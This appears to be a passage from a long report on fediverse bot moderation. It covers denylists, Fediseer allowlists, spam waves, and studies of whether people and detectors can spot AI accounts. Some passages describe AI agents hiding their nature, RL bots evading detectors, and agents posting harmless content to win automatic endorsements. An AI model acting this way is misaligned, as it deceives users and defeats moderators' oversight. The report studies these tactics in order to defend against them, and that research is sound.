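Thousands of bots on botsin.space also depended on one person's time and money. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, the number of accounts active each month on the server rose from 700 to 1,100, and monthly posts rose from just under 1 million to 3 million. Storage and bandwidth became more expensive, and donations never covered the costs. After a Mastodon upgrade slowed the server down in 2024, Colin decided that the only real solution was to spend much more on hardware. He announced the closure on October 29 and stopped all new posts on December 16.

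Several people and organizations offered to pay for botsin.space or take it over. Colin refused, partly because its database could reveal who ran the anonymous bots. At least one offer came from someone he knew to be malicious, who had set up and filled a throwaway account to approach him, according to muffinlabs. If that person had taken over, servers that accepted botsin.space because they trusted Colin would have kept accepting it, since its domain name would have stayed the same.

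Owners had to find somewhere else for their bots. Mastodon can transfer a bot's followers to a new account, but its old posts stay behind. In Mastodon's engineering news, *Trunk & Tidbits, October 2024*, Piper and Chaput (2024) suggested mastodon.bot as one possible home but noted that it seemed to need a software update. A year later, mastodon.bot had only 63 accounts, according to mastodon.help, and was still running version 4.1.11, which lacked security fixes that Mastodon had urged administrators to install in February 2024.

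Piper and Chaput also mentioned ActivityBot, a small program by Terence Eden that lets people host their own bot without joining a Mastodon server. Other bot owners found new servers on their own. *New fediverse instance for my bots* (Bortzmeyer, 2025) describes moving two bots that answer technical questions about the internet. Dispersing bots this way spreads the hosting cost and means that no single closure can remove thousands of them. But a self-hosted bot has its own domain, so an administrator who used to refuse thousands of bots by blocking botsin.space now has to find and judge them separately.

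## Enforcement between servers, 2017 to 2025

Suppose an operator opens forty bot accounts on oak.example, and the bots start recommending a hive sensor to members of elm.example. Oak.example also has 260 human members, and 500 follows connect them with people on elm.example. The moderators of elm.example can't close the bots' accounts, but they can stop the posts in several ways. The most thorough ways also affect the 260 human members, who weren't involved.

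| What elm.example does | Effect on the bots | Effect on oak.example's human members |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards a report | Stops them everywhere, if oak.example's administrator acts | None |
| Limits or suspends the forty accounts | Stops those forty on elm.example, but not new ones | None |
| Limits all of oak.example | Hides present and future bots from people who don't follow them | Their followers still see their posts, but strangers on elm.example don't |
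| Suspends oak.example | Blocks present and future bots | They lose all contact with elm.example, and all 500 follows |
| Federates only with an allowlist | Blocks bots on every unlisted server | The same as a suspension, unless oak.example is on the list |

An allowlist also cuts off the members of every other unlisted server, most of whom have never heard of the hive sensor.

The choice between limiting and suspending a server matters most after the problem ends. For spam in direct messages, Sunny Garden's *Spam Comes To The Fediverse* (2023) recommended limiting the server it came from, because moderators can lift a limit without lasting damage to connections. After even a weekend's suspension, people would have to rebuild all 500 follows by hand.

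Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, measured how defederation affects people on both sides. They studied 214 cases from 2021 and 2022, involving 661 accounts that had been in contact across the two servers beforehand. They compared changes in these accounts' posting with changes in similar accounts that had not lost a connection. People on the blocked servers posted less afterwards, while those on the blocking servers posted as much as before. Neither group's posts became more or less toxic. This isn't very surprising, since Mastodon doesn't tell members of a blocked server about the block or the reason for it.

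So a block seems to do little harm to the server that imposes it, and most of the harm falls on members of the other server. But there were only about three affected accounts per case, so the results may not apply to a block against a server with thousands of members.

Members of Fosstodon, a Mastodon server, worried about such a block in spring 2025, after a moderator's comments on other social media angered people. The moderator and another administrator left, but people still talked of defederating the server. Dr. Drang (2025), in *Staying with Fosstodon*, describes learning of this late and considering a move to another server. Fediverse Report, a newsletter, defended the right to defederate over a moderator's politics, but argued that a server with such a policy should publish it, because its users can suddenly lose touch with friends.

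### How quickly administrators act

All of these measures depend on somebody noticing the bots. *Will Admins Cope?* (Anaobi, Raman and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,740 Pleroma servers for ten months from December 2020. Almost 72% had a single administrator, and very few had a moderator who wasn't also an administrator. During the study, the number of posts grew by 60% but the number of administrators by only 36%.

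On average, 82.3 days passed between a server's first contact with another server and its first measure against that server. Administrators took an average of 19 days to act against gab.com, a well-known right-wing network, and 98 days against the less famous neckbeard.xyz.

These figures only roughly measure how slowly administrators act. The count starts at first contact, and a server may behave well for two months before it causes trouble. On the other hand, the study had to exclude the 55% of connections that already existed when it began, which probably include many of the longest delays. Still, a typical delay of weeks or months is far too long to stop a spam attack that lasts a few days.

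Anaobi and colleagues also built WatchGen, a program that suggests which servers an administrator should check. Its best version, trained on data from the whole network, found 68% of the servers that some administrator had acted against, and 88% of its flags were correct. It did considerably worse when each server could train it only on data from the servers it was connected to. It also relied heavily on how much a server's users posted, so it might overlook a quiet server with 10,000 dormant bots.

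Staffing may have worsened since then. IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2025) covers 184 services with 290 moderators and about 7 million accounts, or roughly 42% of all known ActivityPub accounts. There was one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 a year earlier. IFTAS cautions that the change could come from moderators quitting, growth, or a different mix of servers answering the survey.

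The average also covers servers of very different sizes, and 47% of respondents hosted fewer than 100 accounts. One volunteer can easily manage a server that small on most days, but may be asleep when an attack starts. Only 16.8% of the services had moderators available around the clock. One in five moderators reported trauma or burnout, and spam had become the problem moderators most wanted help with.

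### Shared denylists

Volunteers can save time by sharing what they find. The simplest way is the hashtag #FediBlock, where people name servers they think others should block. Anyone can use the hashtag, so a warning can spread within minutes, but so can a false accusation or one side of a personal quarrel. No editor checks or withdraws posts, so each administrator has to judge the evidence.

The contents of a denylist that administrators can import depend on an editor's judgment or on a rule. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, compared five widely used lists and found that they differed substantially in purpose, criteria and how openly their maintainers explained decisions. Some lists include a server once enough other servers have blocked it. For others, the maintainers judge each case by hand or include only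 the most severe ones. A server can therefore be on one list and not on another without there being an error in either.

A server can stay blocked after it has been removed from a shared blocklist. If an administrator imports a file in March and the maintainer removes oak.example in April, the administrator's server still blocks oak.example until somebody updates its blocklist. Tools such as IFTAS's FediCheck solve this by applying changes automatically, but they also apply new mistakes, and correcting the list doesn't restore lost follows. Importing entries as limits first would make errors less harmful, though it would also let some abuse through.

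The twelve Mastodon moderators whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to block harmful servers before their own members ran into them, but worried about blocking innocent ones. They suggested improvements such as filters for different categories of harm, evidence attached to entries, and a way for moderators to vote together.

In the 2025 survey, 58% of respondents used denylists, up from 50% in 2024. Besides Do Not Interact, IFTAS maintains AUD, a list of abandoned servers. An abandoned server may not have caused problems yet, but if its registration is open and nobody reads its reports, anyone can use it to send spam.

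In Matrix, a shared policy list is itself a room, in which each rule names a user, a room or a server, along with a recommendation (usually a ban) and a reason. A moderation bot such as Draupnir can follow several lists and apply their bans in all the rooms it protects. If twenty communities follow the same list, its maintainers can ban a spammer from all of them with one rule. Anyone with enough power in the list's room can add a rule, so a community that follows the list is trusting all of those people.

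### June 2023: fake accounts on Lemmy

In June 2023, thousands of Reddit users tried Lemmy during a protest against Reddit. Bots began joining in far greater numbers on June 18, and hundreds of thousands of accounts appeared within a week. Most of these accounts did nothing. One group of small servers had 1.22 million accounts and only 46 active users.

The bots signed up on servers that had open registration, no CAPTCHA and no email verification. Some of these were new servers that their owners were still setting up. Lemmy.ninja opened on June 13. Its owners couldn't get email verification to work and left registration open for a few days, assuming the server was too small to attract notice. A few thousand bots signed up, and some other servers defederated from it.

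At the time, the next version of Lemmy was about to remove CAPTCHAs. sunaurus, the administrator of the server lemm.ee, conceded that programs could solve them with some effort, but pointed out that the bots clearly targeted servers without them more often. Lemmy's developers then decided to temporarily restore the old CAPTCHA.

On June 20, sunaurus published a list of suspicious servers. A day later some of the bots began posting spam, and lemm.ee started defederating from the servers that hosted them. Its administrator called this "a lose-lose situation", since the blocked servers were already struggling. lemm.ee kept its exact criteria secret so that the bots' operators couldn't work around them, but it targeted small servers that had grown implausibly fast and exempted popular servers with active moderators. A server that cleaned up its accounts could ask to reconnect, and sunaurus promised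 to check for improvements from time to time.

The first blocks therefore came within about three days of the surge, but deleting the accounts took much longer. Between June 24 and June 30, the public count of Lemmy accounts fell by about 233,000, from 1.82 million to 1.59 million. After the count had risen again to about 1.9 million, a volunteer began writing to the administrators of servers with unusual account numbers. Some administrators hadn't noticed, and others had thought the figures were a software error. Several deleted the accounts, which removed another 144,000.

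Inactivity doesn't prove that an account is fake, since some people had signed up during the rush, failed to log in because the server was overloaded, and gone elsewhere. Nobody established what most of the bots were for. They could have posted spam or voted on posts later, and defederation left them free to do this on any server that hadn't blocked theirs.

### Fediseer: an allowlist built from guarantees

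A Lemmy administrator known as dbzer0 responded to the fake accounts with a script that helped other administrators block the servers hosting them. But an operator can set up hundreds of new domains, and administrators have to add each one to a denylist. An allowlist avoids this problem because it excludes new domains by default. *Fediseer*, by dbzer0, describes a way for servers to build an allowlist together.

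An administrator first claims a server on Fediseer, which sends a key for using the service in a private message to the administrator's account on that server. This shows that the person controls the account, but the server joins the allowlist only when a server already on the list guarantees it. The first guarantees come from a root account that belongs to Fediseer, so every server on the list has a chain of guarantors leading back to the root. Other servers can download the list regularly and refuse servers that aren't on it.

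A small example shows what happens when something goes wrong. Here each server has guaranteed the ones indented below it:

```
Fediseer (root)
└── oak.example
    ├── elm.example
    └── birch.example
        ├── ash.example
        ├── fir.example
        └── 20 spam servers
```

The list has 25 servers. The administrator of birch.example is polite when joining, then guarantees twenty servers that send spam. When people complain, the administrator apologizes and withdraws those guarantees, then guarantees twenty more servers. Eventually somebody notices that birch.example guaranteed all the servers sending spam, and oak.example withdraws its guarantee of birch.example.

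That decision removes birch.example and every server below it, 23 in total. Servers that use the list refuse them after they next download it, and birch.example can no longer guarantee other servers. Ash.example and fir.example also lose their places on the list, although they are run honestly. If their administrators have claimed them, Fediseer automatically publishes a request for a new guarantor. Elm.example can then guarantee both, which would bring the list to four servers.

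If the administrators of oak.example won't act, the root can instead withdraw its guarantee of oak.example. All 25 servers then drop off the list, including elm.example, which had no part in the dispute. Intervening higher up the chain leaves more uninvolved servers in need of new guarantors.

Unlike Advogato's trust calculations, this process depends on people to notice and respond to bad guarantees. A guarantee means only that a server is not a source of spam. Servers can record other judgments of each other as endorsements (approval), censures (strong disapproval) or hesitations (milder distrust). These have no automatic effect on the allowlist, but an administrator can combine the censures from a few trusted servers into a denylist.

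Many administrators may prefer to use Fediseer in this way. IFTAS lists it among the common sources of denylists in its survey, and dbzer0 runs a script that turns censures into blocks. Fediseer is a small operation for a service that other servers may rely on. Its developer has paid for hosting out of pocket, and a page on the donation site Liberapay shows it receiving €0.47 a week from two people. Fediseer also offered to deliver its private messages through an account on botsin.space, which has since closed.

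### February 2024: spam from neglected servers

Mastodon tightened its registration defaults in February 2024 in response to scripted sign-ups that grew out of a feud between groups of Japanese teenagers on the chat service Discord. The new accounts tagged strangers in posts that tried to make one group's rivals look responsible. Fyra Labs' *Cyberbullying Gone Global* dates the first wave to February 15.

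Most people never saw the spam. *Spammy Saturday* (Smith, 2024) cites a poll of roughly a thousand people in which about 6% had received it, often a lot of it. The effect on administrators was more widespread. A software engineer who works on fediverse safety told Discord, in an email seen by TechCrunch, that the attack was costing server administrators hundreds or thousands of dollars in infrastructure. At Sunny Garden, a server with 517 active users, moderators handled 57 reports that month, probably a record.

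Previous attackers had targeted large servers such as mastodon.social, according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks*. Large servers have staff who can close spam accounts. This time the spam came from many small servers, some of them abandoned, so reports went unread and every receiving server had to defend itself. The security specialist Kevin Beaumont, whom Smith quotes, compared the fediverse's lack of spam filters to "email from 1996".

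Administrators blocked or limited the source servers as they found them, which also cut off those servers' genuine users. Misskey.io, a large Japanese server, accepted posts only from accounts that its members already followed. This stopped messages from unknown bots without breaking existing connections, but it also blocked useful messages from strangers. Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, urged administrators to approve new accounts by hand and refuse disposable email addresses. Discord sent the engineer form replies and left the group's chat server online.

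The worst of the spam lasted almost a week. According to Sunny Garden, the attackers apparently agreed to a truce or got bored, and by then the servers they had used had either closed registration or been added to many denylists. Mastodon (2024) released version 4.2.8, with its stricter registration defaults, on February 23, when the wave was mostly over. Hosting companies could install the update for all their customers at once, so it also reached servers whose owners had lost interest.

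An allowlist like Fediseer's would have helped only in part. Its guarantees cover servers, and many of these servers were legitimate and could have received a guarantee before their owners stopped maintaining them. Once the spam started, their guarantors would have had to notice it and withdraw the guarantees, which is quicker than thousands of separate blocks but still depends on someone being available to act.

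On October 8, 2024, somebody used what appeared to be the same script again. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) describes a much faster recovery. In February, volunteers had tried to warn everyone who might receive the spam, but they struggled to get the details to so many independent servers without also telling the spammers how to adapt. In October, they instead contacted the servers sending the spam, because there were fewer than a hundred of them, while as many as 30,000 servers and other services might receive it.

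Within an hour they had a shared spreadsheet of affected servers. They wrote an alert in English and translated it into Japanese and Chinese, and administrators soon began closing registration and deleting the bots. After 24 hours only ten servers were still sending spam. IFTAS advised other administrators to limit those ten. The volunteers complained to the companies that hosted them, which got a few more owners to respond. IFTAS put the last six, which nobody seemed to be looking after, on its Do Not Interact list, and FediCheck blocked them automatically for its users. Almost all the spam had stopped within 48 hours.

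IFTAS was describing its own community's success, and it acknowledges that Mastodon's new defaults probably helped. Even so, the approach makes sense for spam from neglected servers, because their administrators are victims too and are usually glad to cooperate. It wouldn't work against an operator who also runs the server. In that case, only the hosting company or a denylist can help.

### Who controls the lists

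Shared lists give a few people influence over servers they don't run. If hundreds of administrators import the same list, its maintainer can isolate a small server almost overnight, perhaps because of a misunderstanding. Some moderators distrust any central service for this reason. One respondent to the 2025 survey told IFTAS, "you are building mechanisms for government/corporate control".

IFTAS replied that everything it offers is opt-in and transparent, and that it will not support tools that make conformity a condition of taking part. This is a good answer for an administrator deciding whether to use a list, but it helps a listed server much less, because that server never agreed to be listed and can't make others stop using the list. IFTAS itself writes that overwhelmed small communities adopt blocklists they can't vet.

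Fediseer's developer expected disputes over power from the beginning. Anyone is free to copy the software, so groups that disagree about whom to trust can start separate chains, and a server can belong to several. *Can we improve the Fediverse Allow-List Model?* and related posts by dbzer0, the developer, also explain why Fediseer doesn't show how many censures a server has received. A group of fascist servers could censure an opponent many times, and the total would look like an objective rating. Administrators instead have to choose whose censures they care about.

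At first, Fediseer gave servers no official way to answer a censure, so some censured their accusers just to get a reply on record. Fediseer then added rebuttals, which let a server respond without retaliating. A rebuttal can show that an accusation is weak, but it doesn't lift any blocks, and it has no effect on a script that reads only the censures.

IFTAS expects the fediverse to move toward connections by consent, in which new servers would be visible to others but not connected until somebody approved them. This would stop an operator from starting a hundred servers and reaching everyone the same day. It would also be hard on honest new servers, as dbzer0 points out. Their administrators would have to apply to one group after another, and people who find rejection especially painful might not apply at all.

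As a remedy, dbzer0 proposes that some servers act as "feelers". Feelers would accept connections from any server they hadn't blocked, get to know new servers, and publish endorsements of the good ones. More cautious servers would automatically add the endorsed servers to their allowlists. Members of the feelers would have to put up with some abuse on everyone else's behalf, so they would need to be able to handle it.

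Endorsements could be automatic, for instance after a server has exchanged posts for some weeks or months without any reports and has received enough likes, but Fediseer's developer would rather leave them to people. AI agents could easily exploit automatic endorsements, since an operator could fill a new server with agents that post friendly, harmless messages until the server is endorsed. A person could be fooled in the same way, unless they could tell that the accounts were run by AI.

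## Can people and software recognize AI accounts? Experiments from 2023 to 2026

An administrator who can't rely on bot flags has to recognize AI accounts by what they write and do. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) of the University of Notre Dame tested whether people can do this on Mastodon. They set up their own server, where 36 people discussed world politics with one another and with 30 AI accounts. To create these accounts, the researchers invented ten characters, each with a profile and political views, and ran each character on three language models (GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat).

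According to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*, the experiment had three rounds of four days, each with a different model. After each round, the participants said which accounts they thought were AI. They knew that the accounts included both humans and AI, but not the proportion. They were right 42% of the time.

Random guessing would have been right about half the time. The participants probably did worse because people tend to assume that others are human, and AI accounts wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 replies in this experiment. The same people might have scored much better on a server with few bots. The human participants also had to play invented characters, which the researchers described to them in the same way as to the models. This may have made them harder to recognize as people than if they had talked about their own lives.

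The character affected the results much more than the model did. Two of the characters participants detected least often were politically outspoken women with a talent for organization and strategy. Llama 2, the smallest of the three models, was about as hard to detect as the others, and anyone could download and modify it.

A follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), showed posts from the first experiment to 1,095 people. Each person read two discussions with five replies each and marked those they thought came from bots. They were also right 42% of the time, and their most common mistake was to take a bot for a person. Only 54 people judged all five replies correctly in one discussion, and two people did so in both. If everyone had guessed by coin toss, about 66 people would have got one discussion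 right and one person would have got both.

### Newer experiments with people

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied 786 people who worked in groups of three over text chat. Each group had ten minutes to rank survival equipment, debate a moral dilemma or invent a film plot. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents instructed never to admit it. Participants learned only afterwards that some members might have been AI, when the researchers asked them about each teammate.

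Participants identified 31.7% of the agents as AI, but also called 27.6% of their human teammates AI. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. People who knew more about AI did no better. This adds to the Notre Dame result by showing that people can miss most agents and still suspect real people almost as often as they suspect agents.

Written posts are a little easier to judge, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026). In 856 judgments, readers recognized 43.0% of the posts that AI had altered and mistook 22% of the human posts for AI. They recognized 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 37.2% of those altered by Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, so an operator would not have needed the best model to avoid notice, as with Llama 2.

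*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) used whole Reddit-style conversations, and people picked out the human one 61% of the time. Many said the AI conversations were too polite and formal and had no slang or swearing. An operator can presumably change these habits more easily than readers can find new signs to look for.

Practice sometimes helps people recognize AI. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle school students played a group game in which one player was an AI. The odds of a correct vote rose by about 21% with each round, and were about 51% higher on the second day than on the first. Some students learned to ask questions that exposed the AI's lack of a body or its ignorance of what was happening around the students. These answers would be harder for a moderator on another continent to check.

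*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which people did not get better at recognizing bots over five days. The experiment took place on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots, although only 86 of the people took an active part. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions without being caught by a bot detector. Participants could report suspicious accounts every day, but nobody told them whether they were right. Together they reported 42 of the 80 bots and 35 of the 225 people.

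| Experiment | AI that people recognized | Humans they took for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, teammates in a short chat | 31.7% | 27.6% |
| *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, single posts | 43.0% | 22.4% |
| La Gatta and colleagues, accounts that at least one person reported | 52.5% | 15.6% |

Moderators have some advantages over most of these participants, since they can watch an account for weeks and ask each other for advice. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a paper about a Reddit forum where members judge material together, points out that earlier research mostly tested people alone and with fixed examples. None of the experiments above tested an experienced team of moderators, who might do better.

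### What software notices

Yan and colleagues also trained a program on the chats that had fooled their participants. When the program compared an agent with a person, it rated the agent as more suspicious about 98% of the time, and in groups with one agent it identified the agent 95.3% of the time. The agents used fewer small words such as "the" and "of", a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. The participants had instead focused on quick replies and scripted-sounding answers, which were poor clues.

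But the program had an easier task than a moderator. It was trained on other chats with the same agents doing the same tasks, and when it picked a member, exactly one of the three was always an agent. A Mastodon administrator doesn't know how many agents there are or which models they use.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine models imitate replies by users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier trained on equal numbers of human and AI replies told them apart with at least 85% accuracy. After the researchers optimized the AI replies to sound more human, accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%. Many were still recognizable by their emotional tone. Eight of the nine models were small, but the one large model was no better at sounding human.

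The replies that were hardest to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. This matters to a researcher simulating a particular person's opinions, but would matter less to a company that only wants its hive sensor mentioned.

A whole account provides more evidence than one reply. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined an account's profile, the order of its actions, and scores from two programs that estimate whether AI wrote its posts. It represented the order of actions as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply. An account that repeats the same routine might produce ORPORPORP, which a file-compression program can shorten more than a person's irregular sequence. TRACE-Bot was 98.46% accurate on one collection of accounts and 97.50% on another.

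Such scores may be too optimistic. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that tests often divide accounts at random into a training set and a test set. Bots from the same campaign can then appear in both, so the detector only has to recognize a campaign it has already seen. The paper recommends testing detectors on later data and on different platforms, for example by training them on X and testing them on Mastodon.

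La Gatta and colleagues also tested existing detectors on the 80 bots in their experiment. BotBuster, trained on a collection of Twitter accounts, caught 60% of the bots, and 56% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Another detector flagged every account, and about 51% of them were bots, so the test must have included roughly equal numbers of bots and people. On a real server, where most accounts belong to people, both detectors' flags would be right less often.

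The detectors improved after the researchers retrained them on some of the experiment's accounts. The most precise combination of retrained detectors and human reports caught 67.5% of the bots, and 87.1% of the accounts it flagged were bots. This is encouraging for a server that has already identified part of an attack, but it helps less on the first day, when the moderators have no confirmed examples to train on.

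### Detectors trained on Mastodon's declared bots

Few administrators could label thousands of posts by hand, but owners who tick the bot flag have already labeled their bots' posts. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) used these labels to train bot detectors for 50 Mastodon servers. The dataset contained 219,577 public posts from spring 2023, of which 19% came from 3,371 declared bots. All 50 servers had posts by bots, including 13 whose rules did not allow bots.

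The researchers first trained a separate language model for each server on only 128 labeled posts. Each model judged one post at a time from its text. They scored the models with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to bot posts and other posts and penalizes both missed posts and false alarms. The models averaged 0.69 out of a possible 1. On a server with the average share of bot posts, calling every post human would score about 0.45.

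A system called FedMod then let the servers help each other. Each server finds two others with similar trending hashtags and exchanges the numbers inside its partly trained model with them, but not its labeled posts. It averages the three sets of numbers and continues training. This raised the average score to 0.73, compared with 0.70 with randomly chosen partners, so most of the gain came from pairing servers that discuss similar things.

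Performance can vary widely between servers. In the project's separate test on harmful posts, one server's own model scored 0.76 and another's only 0.36. Sharing can also make results worse. When the researchers reversed the labels on half of the servers in that test, FedMod performed worse on the other half than those servers' own models did. Someone running several servers could reverse labels deliberately, and Bin Zia and colleagues leave defenses against this to future work.

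These detectors have a more basic problem when used to find hidden AI agents. Declared bots often post headlines, weather reports and train delays, so a detector can succeed by learning what such posts look like. An agent posing as a beekeeper would post about bees, and if it has no bot flag, the training data labels those posts as human, which teaches the detector to accept similar ones. The score of 0.73 therefore applies to declared bots, which anyone can already identify from their profiles.

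Hidden bots are hard to collect for training detectors, and the ones researchers find may not be typical. Radivojevic and colleagues mention a network of Twitter bots that researchers identified only because some accounts accidentally posted text revealing that a language model had written it. A detector trained on bots found this way learns mostly from those with careless operators.

### Timing and coordination

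The timing of posts can expose a bot whose text is convincing. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) describes a method used on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. A low result suggests that the account posts on a schedule. For example, gaps of 58, 60 and 62 minutes give a result of about 0.03. Gaps of 5, 20 and 155 minutes have the same average but give about 1.1.

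But many people schedule their posts, and an agent doesn't have to post regularly. In the groups where Yan and colleagues mixed two people with one agent, response times did not reliably distinguish the agent, and their program did just as well without using response times.

Timing may be more useful for comparing accounts. If forty beekeepers praise the same hive sensor within an hour, their accounts deserve a closer look, even if each post would be unremarkable on its own. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) recommend looking for this kind of coordination, based on their test of seven platforms for a NATO research center. They bought likes, comments, views and followers for their own posts and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them.

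Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of these accounts, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. Bluesky had removed 55%, but all the fake engagement the researchers had bought there was still online after four weeks. Many of these commercial spam accounts were probably simpler than AI agents. The figures also don't show how many real people the platforms removed by mistake, so a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean detection was accurate.

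The same researchers tested whether software could open accounts automatically. It could on X and Instagram, which usually required a CAPTCHA, and on TikTok and YouTube, which did not. Bluesky immediately suspended the accounts created by software but let the researchers create others by hand without difficulty. The test shows that a CAPTCHA can make automatic registration more difficult without preventing it. It gives no success rate for AI on CAPTCHAs, because the researchers recorded only whether automatic registration was possible on each platform.

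### 200 agents among 10,000 accounts

As with sockpuppets, most of even a good detector's flags can be wrong when agents are rare. Suppose AI agents run 200 of a server's 10,000 accounts, and a detector catches 90% of the agents but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It flags 180 agents and 490 of the 9,800 people, so only about 27% of its 670 flags are right. A moderator who spent five minutes checking each flag would need about 56 hours.

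The table below repeats this calculation with error rates from the experiments. For the two programs, the calculation generously assumes equal accuracy on agents and people, and the same accuracy on new accounts as in the experiments.

| Who or what judges the accounts | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, as in Yan and colleagues | 63 | 2,705 | 2% |
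| A text classifier with 80% accuracy, as in Pagan and colleagues, judging one reply per account | 160 | 1,960 | 8% |
| The detector in the example | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| TRACE-Bot at 98.46% accuracy, as in Wang and colleagues | 197 | 151 | 57% |

Two percent of the accounts are agents, so picking accounts at random would also be right 2% of the time. Human suspicion at the level Yan and colleagues measured would therefore give this server's moderators almost no information.

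The result depends heavily on where a server uses the detector. If a wave of sign-ups brings 400 applications and half come from agents, the detector in the example flags 180 agents and 10 people, so about 95% of its flags are correct. The detector would therefore be much more useful during a wave than for a routine check of all members.

Several independent reports about the same account also help. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, 26% of all accounts were bots, compared with 47% of accounts with one report and 86% of those with four. If reports were equally informative on a server where only 2% of accounts are agents, one report would raise the probability that an account is an agent to about 5%, and four would raise it to about 26%. The 86% figure comes from only seven accounts, so it is very uncertain. Reports may also not be independent, because one operator could use forty accounts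 to report a real person.

### Looking for linked accounts

The result changes a lot if the server looks for groups of linked accounts. Suppose it can divide its 10,000 accounts into groups of 20 that seem linked, for example because they joined at the same time and post the same links. Ten groups consist entirely of agents and the other 490 entirely of people. The detector still catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people, but the server now acts only if the detector flags at least ten accounts in a group.

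An agent group almost always reaches ten flags, since the detector flags 18 of its members on average. In a group of people, the detector flags one member on average, and the chance that it flags ten is about one in 100 million. The server would find all 200 agents without accusing anyone else. Even grouping accounts in pairs helps, if the server acts only when the detector flags both.

| How the server decides | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
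|---|---|---|---|
| One account at a time | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Pairs, if both look automated | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| Groups of 20, if at least ten look automated | 200 | almost certainly none | almost 100% |
| Groups of 20, if the server misses one agent group in ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others | 180 | 98 | 65% |

The second and third rows are based on the optimistic assumption that the detector's mistakes are independent. Members of a real beekeeping club might all join after the same meeting, recommend the same supplier and write in a similar style. If the detector mistakes one of them for an agent, it may well mistake the others too. The last row allows for some of these shared mistakes, and the results are still much better than those from judging accounts one at a time.

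Forty accounts that one person runs by hand could trigger the same alarm, but most moderators would want to know about those too. In the 2017 study of sockpuppets, comparing accounts also worked better than judging them individually. But comparing accounts can't find an agent that works alone.

On the fediverse, the evidence linking an operator's accounts may also be spread over many servers. The administrator of oak.example can see its members' IP addresses and email addresses, while the administrator of elm.example can see only those members' profiles and posts. If an operator opens two accounts on each of twenty servers, no administrator has all the evidence. The servers could pool their records, but most of those records would be about real people.

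### What detection reveals about people

Many of the signals that expose a bot also reveal private things about a person. TRACE-Bot's inputs include an account's location, language, time zone and order of activities. In *The Cost of Comprehension*, astral100, an AI agent designing a labeler to detect undeclared bots on Bluesky, describes this problem. Posting times can reveal when someone sleeps, their vocabulary can reveal their moods and obsessions, and their likes and replies show whose posts they really read.

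Few people would spend hours reading a stranger's old posts, even though they were already public, but an AI agent can read them quickly. astral100 recounts a demonstration in which an agent read about 2,000 posts by one Bluesky user and profiled that person's political views within minutes.

astral100 proposes that a bot detector should use only the signals it needs, and that its methods and thresholds should be public so that people can challenge them. The second proposal has a cost, because operators can read the thresholds too. During the wave of fake Lemmy accounts in 2023, lemm.ee kept its blocking criteria secret for that reason. A server could publish which kinds of data it uses and tell each flagged person why, while keeping the exact thresholds private. People could then appeal, but outsiders couldn't fully check the detector.

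Rules for storing data also matter, because to detect a schedule or a link between accounts, a server has to keep records for some time and examine everyone's to find the few agents. If someone steals those records or the server changes hands, the new holder could use them to identify a person who posts anonymously about an illness or an employer.

People wrongly flagged as AI can lose their community as well as their privacy. Kyle Kingsbury, a Mastodon moderator quoted in *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess*, worries that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community". He writes that he doesn't have the time or emotional energy to screen regular attacks by language models with that risk in mind.

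People can also become suspicious of accounts without using a detector. Hubert (2026) wrote on Mastodon in October that more and more fediverse accounts sounded like language models. He said they replied to people and seemed interested, but he never got a sense of a real personality. He may well be right about many of them, but a shy newcomer writing in a second language could give the same impression. If a server limits that person's account by mistake, users there who don't follow it will no longer see the replies, and the newcomer may never find out why nobody answers.

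## Bluesky's labels and the legal duty to disclose, 2024 to 2026

On Bluesky, anyone who suspects that an account is a bot can publish that suspicion as a label, and readers who trust that person's judgment can set their app to act on the label. Neither the account's owner nor its host has to agree to the label, whereas Mastodon's bot flag requires the agreement of one of them.

### What a label contains

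Suppose Ben runs a labeler called Hive Watch, which looks for undeclared bots among beekeepers, and he decides that an account called Clover is one. His labeler publishes something like this:

```json
{
  "ver": 1,
  "src": "did:plc:hivewatch",
  "uri": "did:plc:clover",
  "val": "undeclared-bot",
  "cts": "2026-06-01T09:30:00.000Z",
  "sig": "(signature)"
}
```

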